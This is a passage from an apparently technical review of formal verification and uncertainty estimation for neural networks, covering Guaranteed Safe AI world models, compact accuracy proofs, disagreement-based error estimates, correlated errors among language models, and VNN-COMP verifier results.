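Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, replies to these critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), arguing that a world model has to be sound but need not be exact. A model that only places a temperature below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the exact temperature, and that may be enough to prove a system safe. Such a model also doesn't require complete starting data.

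She applies this to viruses. She says that to show a virus cannot infect people, a model needs to cover only how each viral protein interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, within a tiny patch of membrane. If no viral protein can help the virus enter a cell, the virus is not infectious. This test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but it would be far simpler than simulating a body. She accepts that it is still beyond current capabilities.

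This argument has the same logic as bound propagation, in which a box that is too large still gives a valid proof. But a verifier's box is sound because it is computed from the network's weights, which are known exactly. The argument here relies on the scientific hypothesis that a model of a cell membrane includes every way for a virus to enter, and new evidence could refute that hypothesis. The test also misses other kinds of harm. Dickson mentions that someone could insert a sequence directly into a cell's DNA with gene-editing tools.

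Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for doubt about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, this bound is about 90%. The calculation is sound, but ε has to come from observation or judgement.

Ammann also proposes a monitor that compares the model's predictions with incoming data and switches to a cautious backup system when they diverge. A critic commenting on her post says monitoring would be pointless if there were a real guarantee, and calls the hope for useful sound approximations "risible". The first point is mistaken, because the guarantee depends on the model and a monitor can detect when the model fails, though it may do so too late. Another comment raises the harder question of how to build a sound approximation of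 human psychology.

Ammann doesn't claim to have one. She considers the approach unsuitable for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do, and recommends it for areas with well-understood science, such as electrical grids. She also points out that the framework allows proved limits on probabilities, so Dickson is wrong to say that its advocates mostly expect failure rates of zero. Dickson supports formal checks of software and of the approximate models inside vehicles. The remaining dispute is mainly about physical systems whose science is good but incomplete. For these systems, the critics are right that the proof is only as reliable as the model. The framework's main advantage is that it makes the model's assumptions explicit, so others can test them.

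### Can AI systems write the specifications?

Dickson accepts that AI helps with proofs. Ammann reports that success rates on miniF2F, a benchmark of formal mathematics problems, rose from 26% to 63% in a year. Those figures date from early 2025, and proof-writing systems have improved greatly since then, partly because a small program can check a finished proof. A system can therefore make thousands of attempts and use the checker to discard the wrong ones.

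No program can check in the same way whether a specification expresses what people want, but AI systems can help to write one. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using them to propose specifications, criticise them, and find cases where two candidates differ. Ammann expects assistants for mathematical modelling to become as useful as programming assistants, and wants people to be able to audit the results. Work on ACAS Xu gives some support for this, since experts revised their view of one property after seeing counterexamples to it.

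As of 2026, AI systems greatly ease the proof step and can speed up the drafting of specifications. People still have to decide what counts as harm, and there must still be evidence that a world model is accurate. If a language model drafts both the specification and the world model, it could make the same mistake in each, and the proof would still pass the checker.

Better proof-writing also doesn't automatically make large networks easier to verify. A proof about a network may need millions of cases unless someone finds structure in the weights that allows a shorter argument.

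### Proving accuracy itself

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for such structure and use it to prove a lower limit on accuracy. Mechanistic interpretability means working out which algorithm a network's weights carry out. They write a program C that reads the weights of a network f and returns a number, and they prove once that

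C(f) ≤ accuracy of f

for every network f of the same design. Running C on a particular network then gives a proved limit for it.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" reports on 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can try them all. The networks were right on 99.92% of inputs on average, but checking every input takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations per network.

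Inspecting the weights showed that the network uses a simple algorithm. It gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copies the numbers in proportion to the attention they receive. Attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't harm the output more than the worst of them alone. The proof can therefore be shorter. For the input 10, 30, 50, 20, it only has to check sequences that keep 50 as the largest number and 20 as the last, and fill the other places with at most one other number from the input. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power.

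Still shorter proofs replace parts of the network with approximations and assume the worst about the errors.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check simplified sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Bound parts of the network separately | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Approximate two parts by simpler matrices | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
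| The same, with cruder limits on the errors | 2²² | 0.0003% |

The averaging trick deals with a problem that also affects interval bounds. Minimising the parts of a sum separately can give a lower bound that is too low, because the parts may use different values of the same variable. For example, let f(y) = y and g(y, z) = −y, where y is 0 or 1. The sum f(y) + g(y, z) is always 0, but the separate minima are 0 (at y = 0) and −1 (at y = 1), which add up to −1. The trick moves the average of g over z, here −y, from the second part into the first. Both parts are then 0, so the lower bound is also 0.

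The accuracy proof covers every input in the domain, so it proves generalisation in the full sense, which local robustness proofs don't. The proof was possible because the task has a formula for the right answer and Gross and colleagues assumed that all inputs are equally likely. Recognising pedestrians has no such formula, and nobody knows the exact distribution of street scenes.

They identify a second obstacle, the small errors left by approximation. In a real network these errors mostly cancel, but a proof that doesn't explain why must treat them as adding up. When they approximated several matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the bound on accuracy useless.

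### Attempts to extend compact proofs

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies the method to networks that combine rearrangements of objects. Five objects have 120 rearrangements, which gives 14,400 possible inputs, so every input can easily be checked. The aim was to grade rival explanations of the networks, on the principle that a more complete explanation should give a higher proved accuracy or a shorter proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) also uses compact proofs to judge explanations. This use makes the proofs valuable even when nobody doubts the network's accuracy.

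Until recently, researchers had to design each proof by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a general recipe based on a crosscoder, a tool that represents a network's internal values at many layers as combinations of shared features. The proof follows the error of this representation through the network:

error at layer l ≤ K × (error at layer l − 1) + new error at layer l.

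K limits how much the layer can magnify a difference. If K were 10 at every layer, an initial error of 0.01 could grow to 100 after four layers, even without any new errors.

Part of the new error comes from features that interact within a unit. In a language model with 33 million parameters, the strongest feature made up 30% of the total feature strength at an average unit. Adding a penalty to the crosscoder's training raised this share to 80% but increased reconstruction error by 20%. The resulting limits are informative for single layers but still vacuous for the full model. In principle, the recipe removes much of the manual work, but the errors still compound.

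Even a tight bound on a language model's loss would not show that the model generalises, because the stated goal is to prove a low loss on the training dataset. Running the model on that data already measures this loss. A claim about new text would still need a statistical argument.

### Evidence that would decide the dispute

The most direct experiment would compare networks with equal test accuracy but different certified accuracy on data from other hospitals, cameras or countries. The new data should differ from the original data by much more than the certified distance. If the networks with higher certified accuracy lost less accuracy on the new data, local proofs would be a useful sign of generalisation. The comparison should include networks trained for robustness without certificates, since the training alone might produce the benefit.

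The best evidence about world models would be the record of systems in use. If a developer proves a limit of one serious failure per million hours, about 3 million hours without a failure would support that limit with 95% confidence. Investigators would also need to establish whether each failure came from a situation left out of the model. Frequent failures of this kind would support Dickson, while a long record without them, for example on a power grid, would support Ammann.

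Researchers could test the specification step sooner by having several teams write specifications for the same system, some with AI assistants and some without. Other experts would then look for behaviour that meets a specification but is plainly unacceptable. For compact proofs, the decisive result would be a useful bound on the accuracy of a network with too many possible inputs to test them all, along with an explicit account of how the proof defines the right answers.

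## Whether low variation shows that an answer is right

Response-variation metrics need neither a specification nor a world model, so they avoid the main difficulties of proof. But they depend on an inference that users tend to make, that an answer is right if several networks, or several runs of one network, agree on it. Amir and colleagues make a similar inference when they select the networks that disagree least.

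Inferring that an answer is right because networks agree on it would be very safe if they made their mistakes independently. Suppose three networks sort inputs into ten classes, each is wrong on 10% of inputs, and every wrong class is equally likely. If their errors are independent, only about one unanimous answer in 59,000 is wrong. If they all make the same mistakes, one in ten is wrong, the same error rate as a single network. A unanimous answer looks the same in both cases, so an engineer needs other evidence to know how far to trust it.

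### When disagreement equals error

If two networks each have a test error of ε, they can disagree on any share of inputs from 0 to 2ε. The share is 0 if they make identical mistakes, and 2ε if they are never wrong on the same input. In 2020, Nakkiran and Bansal noticed that networks trained on separate datasets disagree at a rate close to ε. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found nearly the same result for networks trained on the same data from different random seeds. An engineer could therefore estimate the test error by measuring how often two such networks disagree on unlabelled inputs.

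They explain the match through calibration. Imagine training a very large number of networks, and let q be the share that answer A on a given input. The ensemble is calibrated if, among all inputs with the same q, A is the right answer for a share q of them. With two classes, A and B, the argument has three steps:

1. Pick two of the networks at random. The probability that one answers A and the other B is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q). This is the disagreement rate.
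2. By calibration, A is right on a share q of the inputs, and there a random network is wrong with probability 1 − q. On the remaining share, 1 − q, B is right and a random network is wrong with probability q.
3. The average error is therefore q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q), the same as the disagreement rate.

This holds for every q, so it also holds for the whole dataset. Jiang and colleagues extend the proof to any number of classes.

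Calibration enters only in step 2. If 90% of the networks answer A, the disagreement rate is 18% whatever the right answer is, but the error depends on how often A is right:

| A is right | Disagreement | Average error of one network |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 18% | 10% |
| 90% of the time | 18% | 18% |
| Half the time | 18% | 50% |
| Never | 18% | 90% |

These are error rates for one network picked at random. A majority vote would do better in the calibrated case, where it would be wrong 10% of the time.

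Jiang and colleagues also prove that the gap between disagreement and error can't exceed a certain measure of calibration error. However, the two rates can match without calibration. In one of their examples, 10% of the networks answer A on half of the inputs and 20% on the other half, which gives a disagreement rate of 25%. The average error is also 25% if A is right on a quarter of the first half and never on the second. The ensemble is miscalibrated on both halves, but in opposite directions, so the effects cancel. A match over a whole dataset is therefore weak evidence about any single input.

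Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained 100 networks for each of four settings:

| Difference between the networks | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training data only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training examples only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

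Networks that shared their training data agreed a little too often, so their disagreement understated the error by about three percentage points. A single pair of networks also usually gave a good estimate of the error. The theory doesn't explain this, because an ensemble of two networks is poorly calibrated.

### The same disagreement with a much larger error

The match can fail badly on out-of-distribution inputs. Jiang and colleagues used PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. They took networks already trained on ImageNet, trained them further on one style and tested them on another.

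| Trained on | Tested on | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | Photographs | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| Cartoons | Paintings | 25.6% | 25.3% |
| Cartoons | Sketches | 26.7% | 24.0% |
| Photographs | Sketches | 71.8% | 25.0% |
| Photographs | Cartoons | 67.2% | 21.0% |

An engineer who measures 25% disagreement on unlabelled sketches can't tell whether the networks are wrong on 27% of them or on 72%. Presumably the networks trained on photographs all learned to rely on features such as colour and texture, which sketches lack. Their shared ImageNet training may have contributed, but it isn't the whole explanation, because networks trained on photographs without that training were wrong on 69% of the paintings and disagreed on only 43%.

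Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the method is circular. To find out whether disagreement is a good estimate of error on sketches, an engineer has to check calibration on sketches. This requires labels, and anyone with labels can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this, although they think calibration is a reasonable assumption for inputs from the training distribution.

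Kirsch and Gal also show that the theory doesn't need several networks. If p₁, p₂, … are the ensemble's probabilities for the classes, the expected disagreement on an input is 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …). This would be the expected error rate if those probabilities were correct, and the same formula works with a single network's probabilities. Disagreement in this sense mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

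To test the calibration condition, they trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on new CIFAR-10 images and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet pictures of the same classes. On both datasets, calibration got worse as they included inputs with more disagreement, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. The condition therefore fails where an engineer most needs it. Test error still rose almost in a straight line with disagreement, which supports using disagreement to rank inputs by how doubtful they are, even where it estimates the error rate poorly. However, CINIC-10 is a mild shift, and the PACS results show that a larger one can break the relationship between datasets.

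Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) had already found this deterioration under shift in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures. Accuracy and calibration got worse as the distortions became stronger. Adjusting a network's probabilities on ordinary validation data gave good calibration on similar test data but not on distorted images. Ensembles performed best under strong distortion. Their extra parameters alone did not explain this, since single networks with twice as many filters did no better than the originals. When classifiers of handwritten digits were given pictures of letters, most methods produced confident answers.

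### Using agreement to predict accuracy after a shift

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to use agreement that doesn't require it to equal accuracy. They compared how agreement and accuracy change between the original distribution and a new one:

1. Measure each network's accuracy on labelled data from the original distribution.
2. For each pair of networks, measure how often they agree on the original data and on the new data. This needs no labels.
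3. Convert all these rates with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, and fit a straight line through the pairs: Φ⁻¹(agreement on new data) = a · Φ⁻¹(agreement on original data) + b.
4. If the pairs lie close to the line, use the same a and b to convert each network's original accuracy into a predicted accuracy on the new data.

For CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial fog, the line for agreement had a = 0.870 and b = −0.239. For a network that is right on 95% of ordinary pictures, Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.645, so the predicted value is 0.870 × 1.645 − 0.239 = 1.192, which corresponds to an accuracy of 88.3% on the foggy pictures. The line that Baek and colleagues fitted to the actual accuracies gives 87.4%.

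A refined version of the method had an average error of 1.3 percentage points on satellite images from new places and times, compared with 9.0 points when raw agreement was used as the estimate. Baek and colleagues say the error is at most 2 points wherever agreement follows a line, but in their own results the average error was 3.9 points on a remake of CIFAR-10, even though the line was nearly perfect.

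The method did worse on images of cancer tissue and pictures from wildlife cameras, with average errors of about 5 points. On both, the agreement rates and accuracies were scattered widely around the line. An engineer can see the scatter in agreement without labels and take it as a warning not to rely on the prediction. This is an advantage over raw disagreement, which gave no such warning on the sketches. But the pattern is empirical and has no proof, and Baek and colleagues don't claim that it always holds. The matching lines appeared only for neural networks, not for other kinds of classifier such as random forests.

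The method also depends on how the networks differ. Engineers now often start from one large pretrained model and train it briefly for a task, which may leave the resulting networks too similar. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) reports that among networks made from the same pretrained model, only randomising the final layer's starting weights reliably produced the pattern. Combining models pretrained on different datasets could also work. The method predicts average accuracy, so it can't show whether a particular answer is right.

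### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models can share errors even when they come from different companies, though such models might seem more independent than networks trained from different seeds. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared errors in two large sets of multiple-choice results. In one, covering 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In the other, covering 349 models and questions with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

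Random choice sets a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain part of the result, since good models would agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong. Agreement on a tempting wrong option is still just as misleading, whatever the reason for it. The same problem arises when one model judges another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge that makes the same mistake marks the wrong answer as correct.

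*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) similarly found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models erred independently, a majority would be right about 95% of the time even if each model were right only 70% of the time. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to select it.

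*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, while the typical figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. If three forecasters are equally accurate and have no systematic bias, averaging their forecasts reduces the typical error by about 32% at a correlation of 0.2, but by only 8% at 0.77. Some of the correlation may be unavoidable, because when all three models give an event a 50% chance, their errors are identical whether or not it happens.

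### Answers that are consistent and false

A single model can also repeat the same mistake every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer and 15 randomly sampled answers are all wrong and mean the same thing. They counted such errors in nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using questions on science and trivia. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

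Repeated sampling can miss a larger share of a better model's errors. Suppose a small model makes 30 inconsistent and 10 self-consistent errors per 100 questions, and a larger one makes 10 of each. Repeated sampling misses the self-consistent errors, which are a quarter of the small model's errors and half of the larger model's.

Semantic entropy detected inconsistent errors well, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92 on four models. For self-consistent errors, its AUROCs were between 0.36 and 0.54, close to guessing or worse. This follows almost directly from the definition, since answers that all mean the same thing have a semantic entropy of zero. Other methods also got worse, which is more informative. Classifiers that read the model's internal states scored 0.86 to 0.96 on inconsistent errors but 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent ones, even when Tan and colleagues trained and tested them on the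 same dataset.

Tan and colleagues fed each answer to a second model, trained a classifier on that model's internal states and combined the two scores. This raised the AUROC for detecting self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93. They chose this approach because the models seldom shared such errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent one.

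That figure doesn't necessarily conflict with the high agreement that Kim and colleagues found, because the two studies counted different things. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and the models chose from just a few options. Tan and colleagues used open questions and included those that the larger model answered correctly. A second model can therefore catch many errors, especially if it is better than the first, but agreement between two models is weak evidence that an answer is right when the question is hard for both.

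### Inputs chosen to produce agreement

An attacker can look for inputs on which an ensemble agrees on a wrong answer. An ordinary attack changes an image to raise one network's probability for a wrong class. Against an ensemble, the attacker can instead raise the lowest probability that any member gives to that class. If this reaches 90% in a two-class task, every member gives the same wrong answer, and the total entropy, which is meant to flag uncertain answers, is at most 0.47 bits out of a possible 1 bit.

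There may be no input within the permitted changes on which the networks share a wrong answer, but a failed attack is poor evidence of this. Gradient search missed many of the mutual errors that Amir and colleagues found with a verifier. To rule out a shared wrong answer, an engineer needs a proof that covers all the permitted changes.

### Variation without an error

High variation can also be harmless. If someone asks a language model ten times to name a city in France and gets ten different French cities, every answer is right. Semantic entropy still reaches its maximum, because it groups together only answers that mean the same thing.

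One remedy is to ask a question with a single answer, such as which French city has the most inhabitants. Another might be to count contradictions, such as two different launch years for the same television service, but not compatible answers, such as "Lyon" and "Nice" in response to the original question. Counting contradictions wouldn't help with advice or design, where good proposals can exclude each other.

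Classifiers can also raise false alarms. Suppose that on every input, 60% of an ensemble gives the right answer and the other 40% all give the same wrong one. The majority vote is always right, but two randomly chosen members disagree 48% of the time. An alarm is reasonable when the input is ambiguous, such as a handwritten digit that could be a 4 or a 9.

For metrics that change the input, the task may require the output to vary. ISO/IEC point out in their draft standard that a system may have to respond to a perturbation with a different output, within a given limit. For example, a braking system should brake harder if an obstacle moves closer. An engineer therefore has to decide which input changes should not change the answer, and that decision is a specification, even if nobody writes it as a formula.

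### Which errors variation can reveal

Variation between networks or runs can help reveal unreliable answers when chance decides the answer. This happens when the training data leave a question open and the random seed settles it, or when a language model has no firm answer and picks one during sampling. The confabulations that Farquhar and colleagues set out to detect are of this kind. Variation does not reveal an error when something pushes every network or run towards the same wrong answer, such as a gap in shared training data, a widespread misconception, a tempting wrong option or an attacker.

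It therefore makes sense to have a person check highly variable answers, but not to treat the rest as checked. Suppose that 40% of a model's wrong answers and 90% of its right ones have an entropy of zero. No threshold above zero can catch more than 60% of the errors. Even if all the other wrong answers had a higher entropy than every right answer, the AUROC would be only 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.78. This is about the average that Farquhar and colleagues measured in 2024, so a detector could get this score by finding every inconsistent error and no consistent ones.

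A better experiment would report the error rate among answers that never vary. Researchers could ask several current models questions that have one checkable answer, repeat each question many times, and include subjects far from the models' usual training data. If they found no errors in 300 unvarying answers in a subject, they could be 95% confident that the error rate for such answers was below 1%. A separate set of questions with several good answers would measure false alarms, and a third set, written by people who can see the metric, would show how easy it is to defeat.

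To find out why networks share errors, researchers could train groups of networks on data with different amounts of overlap and test them on the same unfamiliar inputs. If networks trained on separate photographs still gave the same wrong answers on sketches, training them on more varied samples of photographs would not make their agreement more trustworthy. Researchers would need different kinds of training data, or labelled sketches to check the answers.

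## How large a network can be verified

Measuring variation requires only repeated runs, so it works on networks of any size. A proof can take far more computation, because even the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ on/off patterns. Verifiers in 2026 could nonetheless prove properties of a network with 138 million parameters, but they failed on many properties of networks with fewer than 80,000 parameters.

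### Why exact verification is hard

The standard hardness result comes from the Reluplex paper. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, Katz and colleagues proved it by translating 3-SAT into verification queries. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "A or not B or C". Nobody knows a method that is fast on every such list, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

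One hidden layer is enough for the translation. The following version has the same size as the networks in a benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe:

1. Make each variable an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true).
2. For each clause, add a ReLU that outputs 1 when the clause is false. For "A or not B or C" this is ReLU(B − A − C), which is 1 only if B is true and both A and C are false.
3. Let the first output be y₁ = 1 − (the sum of these ReLUs). It reaches 1 only if every clause is true.
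4. Inputs such as 0.5 are neither true nor false. For each variable x, compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 at both ends of the range and positive in between. Let y₂ be the sum over all variables.
5. Ask the verifier for an input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0.

Such an input exists exactly when the formula has a solution. A formula with v variables and c clauses needs only c + 2v ReLUs, so a verifier that was fast on every network could also solve every 3-SAT formula quickly. This makes the search for a counterexample NP-hard. It is also NP-complete, because once we know which ReLUs a counterexample turns on and off, linear programming can quickly find a counterexample with that pattern.

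Recurrent networks read a sequence one step at a time and carry a memory between steps. If the number of steps is fixed, an engineer can write out each step as extra layers and verify the result like any other network. But no program can answer every verification query when the number of steps is unlimited and the arithmetic is exact. Siegelmann and Sontag showed in the 1990s that such networks can simulate any computer program. For example, a ReLU network can store a whole number n, add or subtract 1, and test for zero with ReLU(1 − n). Two such counters and a finite list of instructions are enough to run any program. If the network is built to output 1 when the program stops, a verifier that could always determine whether the output ever reaches 1 could also determine whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

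A similar obstacle arises for transformers whose input can have any length. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) proved in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* that no program can always decide whether an idealised transformer accepts at least one input. This is because the input can be a complete record of a program's run, and attention lets the transformer compare each step in the record with the others. The question becomes decidable if the transformer uses fixed-width numbers, as real computers do, but the worst cases can still take exponential time.

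These results concern the worst networks and are little guide to how hard any particular one is to verify. The benchmark based on 3-SAT contains 100 random formulas with up to 100 variables and 500 clauses, and four tools solved all of them within a limit of about 100 seconds each. On ACAS Xu, Reluplex took days in 2017 and still left some queries undecided. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 queries in under two minutes each, including the property on which Reluplex had made no progress. Faster hardware accounts for some of the improvement. Trained networks aren't guaranteed to be easy to verify, though, so the only way to find out is to run the verifiers on them.

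### Why parameter count is a poor guide

VNN-COMP, an annual competition held since 2020, runs verifiers on cloud computers of equal cost. An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. The table shows how many instances the three best tools of 2026 solved, by proof or counterexample.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT |
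|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 8 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 111 | 70 |
| Binarised traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 36 | 22 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 photo classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 | 158 | 119 |
| Lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
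| VGG-16 photo classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 16 | 15 |

VGG-16 classifies full-size ImageNet photographs. Its 18 properties allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. If only one value can change, the permitted inputs form a short line, and most ReLUs probably stay either on or off along its whole length. The verifier then has few cases to consider, however many weights the network has.

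The vision transformers have only two or three layers and classify small CIFAR-10 photographs. They classify just 59.8% and 62.2% of unaltered images correctly. In each property, all 3,072 inputs can change by up to 1/255, one step on the 8-bit brightness scale. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties.

The benchmark excludes every image for which an attack succeeded or a simple bound gave a proof. The remaining instances are unusually hard, so the comparison exaggerates the difference between transformers and other networks. It still shows that verifying an easy property of a large network can take less work than verifying a hard property of a small one.

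A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer properties, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. This result needs independent confirmation because ACT solved only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances and gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. A false claim of proof would also be hard to expose on the transformer benchmark, since its designers had removed images with known counterexamples.

Several other properties of a problem affect its difficulty:

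- **Number of inputs.** The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so a verifier can divide the input range into small squares. Cutting each side into 100 parts gives 10,000 squares. With 3,072 inputs, cutting each range just once would already give 2³⁰⁷² boxes.
- **Size of the input set.** Another benchmark covers indoor cameras that move slightly, with networks of up to 7.4 million parameters. The best tools solved 99 of its 100 instances, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.
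- **Depth.** Excess in the bounds compounds from layer to layer.
- **Activation function.** Units in the traffic-sign networks output either −1 or 1. A tiny change in a unit's input can flip its output, so a verifier often has to allow both values. No tool proved any of these properties. All 36 instances that α,β-CROWN solved had counterexamples.
- **Property.** The drone benchmark asks whether a controller is stable throughout a region. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of the 68 properties that hold, although the network has just 275 parameters.

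The weights also affect how hard a network is to verify, even when the function stays the same. The tool Relusplitter makes a network harder to verify without changing its outputs by replacing stable ReLUs with unstable ones. For example, a ReLU whose input z always lies between 1 and 3 is stable, because its output is always z. The expression 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) also equals z, but its two ReLUs are unstable because each is on for only part of the range. Certified training, by contrast, makes networks easier to verify. On the Relusplitter benchmark, which mixes original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 instances, while PyRAT solved 94.

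### What the 2026 competition solved

The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them (94%), Vibecheck 3,108 (92%), PyRAT 2,679 (79%) and NeuralSAT 2,637 (78%). These percentages somewhat overstate the tools' performance, because 1,080 of the instances concern one small type of sentence classifier. The official score avoids this by giving each benchmark equal weight. Out of a possible 2,400 points, α,β-CROWN got 2,344, Vibecheck 2,279, PyRAT 1,814 and NeuralSAT 1,726.

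Of the 209 instances that α,β-CROWN left unsolved, 199 came from six image-classification benchmarks. The vision transformers accounted for 77 and the CIFAR-100 classifiers for 40. Most of the rest came from classifiers of small photographs in which every pixel may change.

The tools differed more at finding proofs than at finding counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, combines a standard attack with slope-optimised bounds and never splits a problem into cases. It reported 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, while α,β-CROWN reported 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. SuperSimple also solved 149 of 150 instances on a benchmark of malware classifiers, so that benchmark no longer distinguishes the best tools.

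Competition results come from verifiers that their developers have tuned for known benchmarks. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, instead ran eight verifiers with their default settings on 79 image classifiers, letting each pixel change by up to 0.012. On 2,500 instances with ReLU digit classifiers, at least one of the five CPU verifiers solved 1,913, but only 42 were solved by all five. At least one of the three GPU verifiers solved 2,308, and 948 were solved by all three. On digit classifiers with tanh, a smooth activation function, the GPU verifiers together solved 319 of 600 instances, while the CPU verifier VeriNet alone solved 556. The verifiers date from 2022 or earlier, but the result suggests that an engineer who fails with one tool should try another.

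*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The 2026 competition had 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. Because the benchmarks changed, the total scores don't measure progress between the two years.

α,β-CROWN won both times. NeuralSAT fell from second place to fourth, partly because of penalties. An incorrect result loses 150 points, while a correct one earns 10, and NeuralSAT received 86 penalties on the sentence classifiers alone. If those answers had simply counted as unsolved, it would have finished just ahead of PyRAT.

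The new file format for specifications also allows properties that involve several runs of one network, such as monotonicity, or several networks, such as a limit on how much two networks disagree. On a new benchmark about the monotonicity of ACAS Xu networks, four tools found counterexamples to all 50 properties.

The most surprising entry was Vibecheck, which came second. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using Opus 4.8. They describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI system wrote the code at their direction. It combines most of the known techniques, including bound propagation, mixed-integer programming and slope optimisation, with a branch-and-bound solver for GPUs that they call "maybe new".

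Vibecheck received no penalties in the main track, which is strong evidence that AI systems can greatly reduce the work of building a verifier. The evidence that they can extend what verifiers can prove is weaker. Among the benchmarks where α,β-CROWN had no penalty, Vibecheck solved more instances than α,β-CROWN on only one, by a single instance.

### Certified accuracy

Many of the 94% of competition instances that were solved have counterexamples, so 94% isn't the share of images that verifiers can certify. Certified accuracy better measures what an engineer can obtain. Konstantin Kaulen trained six classifiers with a recent form of certified training for one of the 2026 benchmarks, and describes the results as state of the art. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

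| Images and largest change per pixel | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

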